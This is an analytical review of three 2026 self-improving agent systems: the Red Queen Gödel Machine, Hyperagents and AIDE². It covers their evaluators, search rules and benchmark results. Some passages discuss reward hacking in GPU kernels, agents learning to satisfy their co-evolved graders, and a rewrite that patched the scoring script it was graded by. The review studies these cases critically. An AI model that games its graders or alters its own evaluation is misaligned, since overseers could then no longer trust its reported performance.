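All these systems depend on an evaluator that people supply. That works for bug fixes, which have tests, but no program can check whether a scientific paper is good. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they grade. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

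The search runs in epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents' work. Meanwhile, the system develops new evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score is used for the next one.

The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from two evaluators aren't comparable. It regrades old work only when the search needs a new score, and it replaces evaluators less and less often. If each replacement point comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, regrading adds at most two evaluations for each one in the budget. Regrading everything after every evaluation would make the total number of evaluations grow with the square of the budget.

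Iacob and colleagues compare this with a version of the Huxley–Gödel search whose evaluators never change. In coding, where tests exist, the evolving evaluator is a code reviewer whose judgment supplements the tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the agent produced with evolving evaluators passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, against 75 percent for the fixed version. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The same model at that setting scored 68.8 percent in a simple harness. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7 against 69.9 percent.

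Part of the benefit may come from the coder and the reviewer sharing code. In the DeepSWE run, 83 percent of the accepted code changes affected shared parts, so a better tool for reading code could help both.

The results are harder to interpret for tasks without tests, such as writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 percent of the papers from the evolving system and 21.8 percent from the fixed one, which used similar resources for search. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, but without it the acceptance rates were still 42 and about 26 percent. No human reviewed the papers, so the experiment can't show whether they are better science. It does show that the agents got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some that had not guided their search.

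In proof writing, whether the best evolved agent beats a pipeline designed by people depends on which graders score the proofs. On a scale from 0 to 7, the agent averaged 4.33 and the pipeline 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues removed their own evolved grader from the panel, the agent's lead disappeared, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08. Even with that grader included, the pipeline earned full marks on more of its proofs, 55 percent against 48.3 percent. Either the evolved grader detects merits that the others miss, or the agent learned to write for the kind of grader it evolved with. Human grades for the new proofs would show which explanation is right.

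The main risk of letting evaluators evolve with the agents is that the two can drift together, with each new evaluator rewarding what the agents already do and scores rising without the agents improving. The anchor is meant to prevent this. If measured anchor scores are accurate to within 3 points, a new evaluator is guaranteed to be at most 6 points worse on the anchor than the one it replaces. But this guarantee covers only examples like those in the anchor. An evaluator can agree with people about existing papers and still overrate a new style of bad paper that no person has graded.

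Iacob and colleagues found this kind of bias in the reviewer from the fixed system, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, they collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of both AI and human papers. It was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient reviewer but still agreed with the human decisions 80 percent of the time.

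Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has checked that. The remedy also treats every acceptance of an AI paper by the old reviewer as a mistake, so any reviewer that accepts a good paper from that group is penalised. For work that people can't yet score reliably, someone still has to read a sample of what the agents produce.

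## Hyperagents: making the improver itself editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code based on a diagnosis from a separate step, which people wrote and no agent can change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves the diagnosis into the agent's own program, where the agent can edit it too. Jenny Zhang led both projects, and the new system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and most of its search.

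### One program with two jobs

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and an improver. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, such as grading a mathematical proof. The improver, which Zhang and colleagues call the "meta agent", edits the program, including its own code. This avoids an endless series of improvers, each needed to improve the one below it.

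Zhang and colleagues kept the starting version simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. The improver can run commands and edit files, and it receives the locations of the code and past test results, along with the number of rounds left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

Each round works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's own improver selects what to change. A search of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), including 33 million for editing.

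The rule for picking parents is the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that it compares each agent's score with the average of the top three agents' scores instead of a fixed 50 percent. This matters once scores are high. Under the old rule, an agent at 90 percent was only 3 percent more likely to become a parent than an agent at 80 percent with the same number of children. Under the new rule, it is 86 percent more likely if the top three average 90 percent.

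In the main experiments, the system can't edit this rule, the evaluator, the tasks, the language models or the number of rounds. But the improver chooses what kind of change to try and can rewrite how it chooses, so the system can adapt part of its exploration strategy. In one run, the improver wrote itself a rule to attempt fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and only safe ones when two or fewer did.

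### Why coding skill is not enough

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because editing an agent is itself a coding task, so its rationale doesn't carry over to other fields. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at finding faults in its own code. Zhang made the same point about mathematics and paper review in VentureBeat's *Meta researchers introduce hyperagents to unlock self-improving AI for non-coding tasks*. She added that a system with a handwritten improver can improve only as fast as people can maintain that improver.

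An editable improver should therefore bring little advantage on coding itself, and the results are consistent with this. Over five runs of 80 rounds, the hyperagents' median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained slightly less but finished higher, at 30.7 percent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a leak in this benchmark set-up, which the Hyperagents team confirmed, though the models in these runs may not have exploited it.

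### Paper review and robot rewards

Each search in the main comparison covered two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. During the search, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

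Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times for 100 rounds. These are the median held-out scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
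| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

With only five runs, this kind of interval stretches from the worst run to the best. The worst run of the full system therefore beat the best run with a fixed improver on both tasks, as well as the best run without an archive. This is unusually clear evidence that the editable improver and the archive both matter in this system.

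The size of the gap on paper review is misleading, though. The starting agent scores zero because it doesn't answer in the required format, so its score doesn't measure how well it can judge papers. One agent accepted 99 percent of the papers and was right 49 percent of the time, which suggests that about half had been accepted. An agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would score about 0.5. Even the best run with a fixed improver, at 0.130, must have failed to give a valid answer for most papers. So the comparison mainly shows that an improver with a one-sentence instruction couldn't repair the output format in 100 rounds, while one that could rewrite its own instruction repaired it every time.

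This problem affects the robot task less, although many of the starting agent's reward functions didn't run there either. The fixed improver achieved about half of the full system's gain on this task. The obvious reward for this test is the height of the robot's body, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can and scores 0.348. A jump goes higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which briefly lowers the score. Standing tall is therefore a local optimum, and the best runs with a fixed improver or without an archive ended at exactly 0.348. The full system almost always produced rewards that made the robot jump.

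The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is the strongest baseline, because people rewrote its diagnosing prompt to suit the new tasks. The full system had a higher median on both tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Letting the system edit its improver did about as well as having people tailor one. This saves labour, but it doesn't show that the edited improver is better than a good hand-written one. The version without an archive is a weak baseline, as it was in the original Darwin Gödel Machine tests.

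The evaluator for paper review is also weak, because it measures agreement with past decisions rather than the quality of the reviews. Those decisions are public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have memorised some of them.

### What the improvers added to themselves

In one run, the improver first instructed the paper-reviewing agent to be rigorous and critical, but this proved unreliable. Fifteen rounds later, it replaced this instruction with a procedure in which the agent lists a paper's weaknesses from a checklist and then applies set rules to decide. For the robot task, the improver wrote a reference guide to the simulator, which stopped the agent from using variables that don't exist.

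The improvers also built tools for their own work. Some wrote code to record every agent's scores and calculate whether recent rounds were better than earlier ones. Others added a memory file. According to one entry, agent 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, agent 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. A later entry recorded that agent 66 accepted 94 percent of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent. The entry also included a plan for stricter criteria.

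Nobody had asked for these tools, and keeping records is useful for improving almost anything. Zhang and colleagues think the tools explain why the improvers also work in other fields. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from reading the code. Removing the memory or the score records from a finished improver and testing it again would show how much each contributes.

### Measuring an improver with imp@k

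To test an improver separately from the agent it improves, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new task agents, each descended from $A$. If $E$ is an agent's score, then

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} E(A') - E(A).$$

In practice, they pick the new agent that scores best on a separate set of validation tasks and report its gain over the starting agent on the held-out test. If the starting agent scores 0.10 and the chosen one scores 0.55, then imp@k is 0.45. The improver stays frozen, so it can't get better while it is being tested.

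The measure treats all gains as equally hard, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1, so it compares improvers fairly only when they start from similar agents. It also counts rounds rather than computing time, and an evolved agent may call its language model more often within a round, up to a time limit.

### Transfer to mathematics grading

The new field was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent receives a problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a proposed solution, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of solutions it grades the same as a human expert.

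Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it rather than by its own score, which is similar to the Huxley–Gödel Machine's clade measure. They multiplied each gain by 0.6 for each generation of descent, so a 0.20 gain counted as 0.12 for a child and 0.072 for a grandchild. They then froze the improver and gave it 50 rounds on the new task.

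The original improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0, and so did improvers from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine. The transferred hyperagents had a median of 0.630. To find out which part was responsible, the researchers repeated the test with only the old task agent or only the old improver transferred:

| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
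| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows make up a swap test, in which the old and new improvers started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. The new improvers' worst result was four times the old one's best. The experience that made the new improvers better came entirely from other fields, so this is the best evidence so far that skill at improving agents can transfer from one kind of task to another.

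The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the gain comes from fixing the format. One evolved grader recorded that about 35 percent of the solutions deserved full marks. An agent that always gave full marks in the right format would then score around 0.35, so perhaps half of the 0.62 required no grading skill. A second swap test, starting from an agent that already gives grades in the right format, would show how much of the advantage remains.

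Extra computation could also explain part of the gain. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that, in many settings, a large share of the gain from rewriting a harness comes from overfitting or extra computation per answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which *Dalek* cites for its comparison with extra computation, also found that rewritten harnesses showed limited generalisation to held-out tasks. The Hyperagents experiments guarded against overfitting by using held-out tests, but they didn't give every version the same amount of computation.

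Other work gives some support for transfer. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) gives the improver a component that predicts what an edit will do. After this component evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, the researchers moved it to mathematics grading, where it raised median held-out accuracy by 8 points over Hyperagents. Without the earlier experience, the component gave only half that gain. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to draw lessons from an agent's attempts. These lessons helped on new types of task and sometimes in quite different environments.

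*Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) reports smaller effects. It keeps the agent's learned skill for making improvements, resets everything the agent has learned about the tasks, and restarts the agent on unseen tasks. The skill beat the one learned by a rival method by 1.16 points with one language model and 0.55 with another.

### Whether the gains compound

If improvement skill builds on itself, a system that starts with a good improver should increasingly outperform one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 rounds of mathematics grading in which the improvers could keep rewriting themselves. Runs that began with the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

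In this experiment, earlier experience gave the search a head start but did little to raise where it levelled off. The transferred improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds while frozen, and running four times as many rounds with self-editing allowed added about 0.01. The original agent nearly caught up when it had enough time. Zhang and colleagues note that gains are harder to make at this level and read the result as support for the possibility of compounding, but the scores are more consistent with a head start.

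The system improved on a good human design, ProofAutoGrader, a grading agent written by the benchmark's creators. It raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The old grader tended to call solutions either correct or worthless, and the new one recognised 43 "almost correct" solutions, compared with 13 for the old one. The average size of the errors barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175, partly because mistaking a score of 6 for a 7 is a small error.

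*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for recursion. What a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improver must use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. The transfer experiment is good evidence for the first condition, but it froze the improver, so it can't address the second. A direct test would have an early improver and a late one each rewrite the same starting improver, then compare the two results by imp@50. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a system in which each new agent becomes the next improver. Its ablations suggest that letting the improver evolve contributes to success, but they don't separate the two conditions.

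Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Their reasons are the limited benchmarks, the frozen language models, the fixed evaluators and the fixed rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They think this may be because the tasks and evaluation were fixed.

### Letting the system choose its own parents

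In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random selection, and the improver could replace it at any time. They compared this version with one that selected parents at random throughout and with the usual hand-written rule, again over five runs each on papers and robots. The scores are averages over the two held-out tests:

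| Rule for choosing parents | Median | Worst to best run |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Written by people | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The editable version closed about 60 percent of the gap between random selection and the hand-written rule. At least three of its five runs beat every random run, and at least three runs with the hand-written rule beat every run of the editable version. But the hand-written rule had the worst run of all, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few runs, an exact version of the paper's test can reach the usual significance threshold only if one method does better in all five pairings.

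In every run, the improver replaced random selection within the first few rounds with a variant of the UCB bandit rule. If an agent has $n$ children, the archive contains $N$ children in total, and $w$ controls the amount of exploration, the new rule gave the agent the value

$$\text{score} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}.$$

With $N = 20$ and $w = 1$, an agent that scores 0.7 and has four children gets 1.48, and an agent that scores 0.5 and has none gets 2.24, so the rule favours the weaker but unexplored agent. This rule appeared repeatedly, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the improver recognises a generally useful principle. The repetition probably also reflects the language model's training, since UCB is a textbook method.

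The improvers then extended the rule by adding random choice weighted towards high scores, with the amount of randomness depending on recent progress, and bonuses for variety, recent agents and the best performers. Several runs included a check for stalling, which multiplied the exploration weight by 1.4 when the variance of the scores fell below 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1). Agents that all scored between 0.6 and 0.7 would therefore count as stalled even if the best score were still rising.

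Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evolved rules fell short because they had become complicated and sensitive to their settings. The improvers reliably wrote sensible parts but didn't consistently combine them into a strong strategy.

The set-up may have contributed to this. In the published procedure, the newest agent in the archive supplies the code that picks the next parent, however well that agent performs. When the next child comes from a different branch, its code takes over, so a good rule can drop out of use after a single round. The system also never scores these rules. It chooses parents for their performance on the paper and robotics tasks, which a better rule for choosing parents doesn't improve. EvoX at least measures progress under each strategy and builds on the ones that did well.

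Starting from random selection also limits the experiment, because it only tests whether the system can find something better than chance, which these improvers probably did. Starting from the hand-written rule would test whether the system can improve a strategy that people have already tuned.

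## AIDE²: a research agent that rewrote its own exploration strategy

Hyperagents never scored the rules it wrote for choosing parents. AIDE² avoids this problem by improving agents whose job is to search. An agent with a better exploration strategy finds better solutions for the same money, so the strategy affects the agent's own score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. All five authors work at Weco AI, which sells research agents of this kind.

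### Two nested searches

In the inner loop, an agent receives working code and a way to measure it, such as a program that trains a model and the accuracy of that model. The agent edits the code, runs it, reads the score and edits again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model's charges and the cost of running the code. It then returns the solution it considers best.

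During the search the agent sees only a public score. The evaluator then scores the returned solution on private data that the agent has never seen. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent's private scores on them are $s_1$ to $s_T$, its grade is their average:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}.$$

The system runs each task several times and averages the results, since two runs of the same agent can end quite differently.

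In the outer loop, a second agent treats the first agent's code as the thing to improve:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works through all the tasks on the same budget.
3. If its grade is the highest yet, it becomes the version that the outer agent edits next. Otherwise the old version stays in place.

About a quarter of the graded proposals that the loop rejected had beaten the best version on the public score, so the loop would have accepted them if it had relied on public scores instead of private data. The fixed budget similarly stops a version from raising its grade by spending more.

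The tasks were of three kinds: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses. Srikanth and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the inner agents and Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer one. They chose the cheaper model for the tests because testing a version costs far more than proposing it, and Gemini 3 Flash did as well as more expensive models at these budgets.

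The search started from AIDE₀, a cut-down version of Weco's earlier agent AIDE. It can draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one. The outer agent was AIDE-human, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years for use in its product. Srikanth and colleagues also used AIDE-human as the baseline for the agents the search discovered.

Both language models, the tasks, the budgets, the acceptance rule and the outer agent stayed fixed during the run, so the improver never changed. The outer agent edited each accepted version in the next step, but the accepted versions did none of the editing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, lists AIDE² among the software loops that researchers now call recursive because they improve something outside a frozen model. Under the stricter definition, however, the run was an ordinary search over agents. It would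 become recursive if a discovered agent took over the outer loop, which Srikanth and colleagues tried in a separate experiment.

### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention and covered 100 versions, the original and 99 proposed rewrites, averaging a little under two hours per version. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks, so about three-fifths of the rise was needed to match it.

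Part of the rise may come from a fix to the scoring rather than from better search. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them. The final version, AIDE₈₅, includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues rightly point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. But a version with the patch can earn marks on that task that earlier versions lost to the crash, and the published grades don't separate this effect from the others. The patch was harmless, but it shows that the code under test could affect the code that graded it, and the same access could have let a rewrite raise its own grade.

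Two more runs under the same protocol produced two and four accepted rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues report outside benchmark results only for agents from the main run, which had the most accepted rewrites, so agents from a typical run could perform worse.

### From greedy search to five styles

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution. On one contest problem that Srikanth and colleagues traced, nearly every solution descended from a single draft. AIDE₈₅ instead gives each draft one of five styles: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble (combining several methods), tuned specialist, or robust and simple. It then searches as follows:

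1. It picks a style. On 70 percent of steps it uses UCB1, the bandit rule that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. On the other 30 percent it uses a softmax, a random draw in which styles with a higher best score are more likely to win.
2. It takes the highest-scoring solution in that style and works on it. The new solution inherits the style.
3. Every five steps, it takes the best solution of any style and improves it under a different style. Srikanth and colleagues call this a fork.

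In the example of the scheduling program stuck at 60, AIDE₀ would never return to the design that started at 40 and needed a dozen repairs to reach 90. AIDE₈₅ would keep that design if it was the best in its style, and would repair it again each time the search picked that style. If the search picked all five styles equally often, a dozen repairs would take about 60 steps. This works much like a MAP-Elites grid with five cells, except that a program's cell depends on the instruction that produced its draft, not on a measured feature of the program.

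The search is still greedy within each style, so a promising draft gets no further work if a better one has the same label. Forking could make this worse. If a fork takes the label of its new style, a descendant of the program at 60 would become the best solution in that style, and the search would again abandon the design at 40. Four or five forks could leave the search working on relatives of the same program in every style. Forking still has an advantage over a fresh draft, which would throw away the good solution the search already has.

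The five styles, the 30 percent and the five-step interval stay constant while AIDE₈₅ works on a task, so its strategy is fixed, although an automated search wrote it. EvoX changes its strategy during a run and judges each one on a window of perhaps ten candidates. AIDE² judges a strategy by the final result of complete runs, so the grade includes benefits that appear late, but it has to run a full set of tasks for every strategy it tries.

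The outer agent proposed strategies that respond to a stall. One version that explored more when progress stopped scored 0.040 below the best agent at the time, and one that decided between refining and restarting scored 0.078 below it. A population divided into islands, as in AlphaEvolve, scored 0.021 below it. Each result is for a specific implementation, and a better implementation of the same idea might have beaten the best agent.

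Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post from a company that builds AI agents, calls the discovered policy novel and notes that Weco's team had not implemented anything like it. The combination may be new, but UCB1 dates from 2002, and the improvers in Hyperagents also repeatedly wrote variants of it.

### Shorter prompts and unused parts

AIDE₈₅ also changes the language model's prompts. AIDE₀ puts every earlier solution and its output into each prompt for drafting or improving, so the prompts grow throughout a run. AIDE₈₅ instead provides a short summary of the original code and recent attempts. If at least 15 percent of a run's candidates have failed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others.

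Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can take more steps on the same budget, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the exploration strategy. FML-Bench, one of the outside benchmarks, limits the number of steps instead of the cost. AIDE₈₅ still beat AIDE₀ there, so extra steps can't be the whole explanation. But a shorter prompt may also help a model reason better, and five of AIDE₀'s 54 runs on that benchmark ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window.

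Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the discovered agents matter and which are leftovers. For example, AIDE₈₅ penalises a solution whose score is far from the median of the top solutions, to avoid lucky winners. When the researchers replayed this rule on the finished runs, it had never changed which solution the agent selected. To measure the value of the new strategy, researchers could put greedy selection back into AIDE₈₅, leave the rest unchanged and rerun the benchmarks.

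### Results on outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench consists of programming contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of tasks that involve improving research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the tasks used for selection. AIDE₄₇ is the best version from the first half of the run. The table gives average scores with one standard error.

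| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks by more than the errors would explain, which is good evidence that the search found real improvements. It found most of them by step 47, and the second half of the run produced a clear gain only on the contest problems.

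The comparison with the human-built agent is closer than it looks. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within the margin of error. The human-built agent did no better on ALE-Bench than the cut-down AIDE₀, so two years of engineering had apparently brought no benefit on that kind of problem. Srikanth and colleagues call the human-built agent a strong baseline because it scored above six other agents on FML-Bench, where it and AIDE₈₅ are practically tied.

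On the weather task, all four agents could evidently find a good solution, but only the two discovered agents did so reliably. Both made the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three runs, with nearly identical gains. AIDE₀ and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. This was a single task with three runs per agent, so it can't show how the discovered agents would do in other sciences.

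The improvements also carried over to other language models, though not evenly. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, the better harness more than made up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE₈₅, while Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 scored 1,796 in AIDE₀. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in either harness, so some of what the search discovered may matter less as models improve.

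### Eight days against two years

The Weco result attracted attention mainly because eight days of machine work beat two years of human work. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), a newsletter issue published after Weco's first announcement in July, described this as beating hand-tuning "at two orders of magnitude less time".

That comparison leaves out what the loop started with. AIDE₀ already had the tree search and the three operations that people had designed for AIDE, and the agent that wrote the rewrites was the product of the two years. Weco's engineers also had goals beyond the single number that the loop spent eight days improving. Their agent has to work with existing product features and run on the company's systems, and Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered agents are complex and harder to deploy.

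Weco has a commercial interest in how people read the result. Its documentation calls its product an "autoresearch engine" and describes the same loop of proposing a change, running it and building on what works. Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, who co-wrote the AIDE² paper, are the company's co-founders and its chief executive and chief technology officer, according to the profile that accompanies Jiang's talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. They chose the selection tasks, the outside benchmarks and the baseline, which is their own agent. But the paper also reports ties, dead code and an inconclusive experiment, which makes it more credible than most company announcements. An outside group could test the main claim fairly cheaply by running AIDE₈₅ against rival agents on new tasks, without repeating the search.

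### The fall in reward hacking

A search that selects agents for high scores might produce agents that cheat. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster kernels for graphics processors, a kind of task the search had not used. Each agent saw only how fast a kernel ran in a fixed test, isolated from any larger program. The researchers then put the kernels into the training programs of three real models. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2 percent faster in the test and then either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed.

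The rate fell from 55 percent for AIDE₀ to 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅. The human-built agent's rate was also 39 percent. There were 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so these percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the three-case gap between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent could easily be chance. Noqta gives different figures from Weco's July report: 63 percent for AIDE₀, 34 for AIDE₈₅ and 42 for the human-built agent. The agents rank in the same order, but the rates evidently depend on details of the test.

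A kernel also can't count as hacking unless it runs faster in the test, so an agent that sped up nothing would have a hacking rate of zero. Publishing each agent's average speedup in real training alongside its hacking rate would show whether AIDE₈₅ produces more real speedups or just attempts fewer ambitious kernels.

Cheating fell even though nobody asked the outer agent to reduce it, plausibly because of the private grade. A version that tuned its solutions to the public score would do badly on the private data and be rejected. Every coding prompt in AIDE₈₅ also includes an instruction that the private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. That instruction alone might account for much of the fall. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, but adding the instruction to AIDE₀ would be an easy check.

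### What noise does to acceptance

The outer loop keeps the version with the highest grade, but the grades are noisy. The same agent can search well in one run and badly in the next, and scoring a given solution can be noisy too. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search, since every later proposal starts from it.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the best version so far has a true quality and a recorded grade of 0.750. A rewrite with a true quality of 0.742 has a 21 percent chance of scoring above 0.750 and replacing it. If it scores 0.760, the loop now has a worse agent and a higher score to beat. If the next rewrite has a true quality of 0.752, it is better than both earlier versions, but the loop will reject it 79 percent of the time.

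The number of acceptances is therefore weak evidence of progress. If all 99 proposals were equally good, luck alone would produce about four acceptances on average, and seven or more in about 11 percent of runs. The two further runs, with two and four acceptances, did no better than luck by this measure. Real proposals are often much worse than the version they would replace, so chance acceptances should be rarer than this calculation suggests, but the published counts can't show whether the acceptances reflect progress or luck.

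The size of the gain is more convincing. For luck to raise the best of 99 grades by 0.075, the errors in those grades would need a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues describe shortfalls of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, but not the islands' loss of 0.021. Luck probably explains some of the rise, but not most of it, which agrees with the results on the outside benchmarks.

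Noise also causes false rejections. A strategy that credited a solution for the success of its descendants missed acceptance by 0.004. SimpleTES and the Huxley–Gödel Machine both use this idea. A gap that small is almost no evidence about whether the idea works, though Noqta lists it among those the loop discarded because they "underperformed". Changes to the exploration rate missed by 0.006, and at least five ways of guarding against solutions that won by luck missed by 0.007 or more.

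Running every task four times as often would halve the errors but quadruple the computation. Regrading a version only when it seems to have won would take less. The main run had seven apparent winners, so regrading them all would have added about 7 percent more evaluations. Replacing the winning grade with the new one would also remove the inflated bar. This would catch many false acceptances, but it would not help a good rewrite that had an unlucky first grade.

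### The ignition test

In the main run, a human-built outer agent improved another agent. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they called the ignition test, which swaps the outer agent to see whether a discovered agent does that job better than the agent that discovered it. The human-built agent and AIDE₄₇ each had three runs, all starting from AIDE₄₇, with 50 steps to improve it. When AIDE₄₇ was the outer agent, it was rewriting its own code.

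The best grades at the end averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that AIDE₄₇ showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver.

Three runs per group are too few to show much. Even if all three runs with one outer agent had finished above all three with the other, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in ten. The groups differed by only 0.002, which is less than the gaps the researchers treat as noise in a single grade. Each final grade is also the best of many noisy ones, so it is probably a little too high in both groups.

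Scores may also have a ceiling. The main run, which amounts to a fourth attempt by the human-built agent to improve AIDE₄₇, ended at 0.778. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe that self-improving systems tend to level off at a point set by how good the system is and how well people measure improvement. If Gemini 3 Flash can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks and budgets, any competent improver will end there, and we can't tell from the final grades which improver is better.

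When there is a ceiling, speed is the more informative measure, and it favours AIDE₄₇. But one fast run can shift an average of three a lot, and the level that counts as close to final was known only after the runs ended. Noqta concludes that each generation improved the product but not yet the process. That conclusion is too strong, since the test was too small to rule out improvement in the process.

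A decisive test would need many more runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two improvers 80 percent of the time, the usual standard, takes about 17 runs of each. At the main run's pace of 50 steps in four days, 34 runs of that length would take 136 days one after another. The final agents should then be tested on the outside benchmarks, because a high grade on the selection tasks may be partly luck. The three benchmarks with a cost limit would add up to $875 per agent, or nearly $30,000 for all 34.

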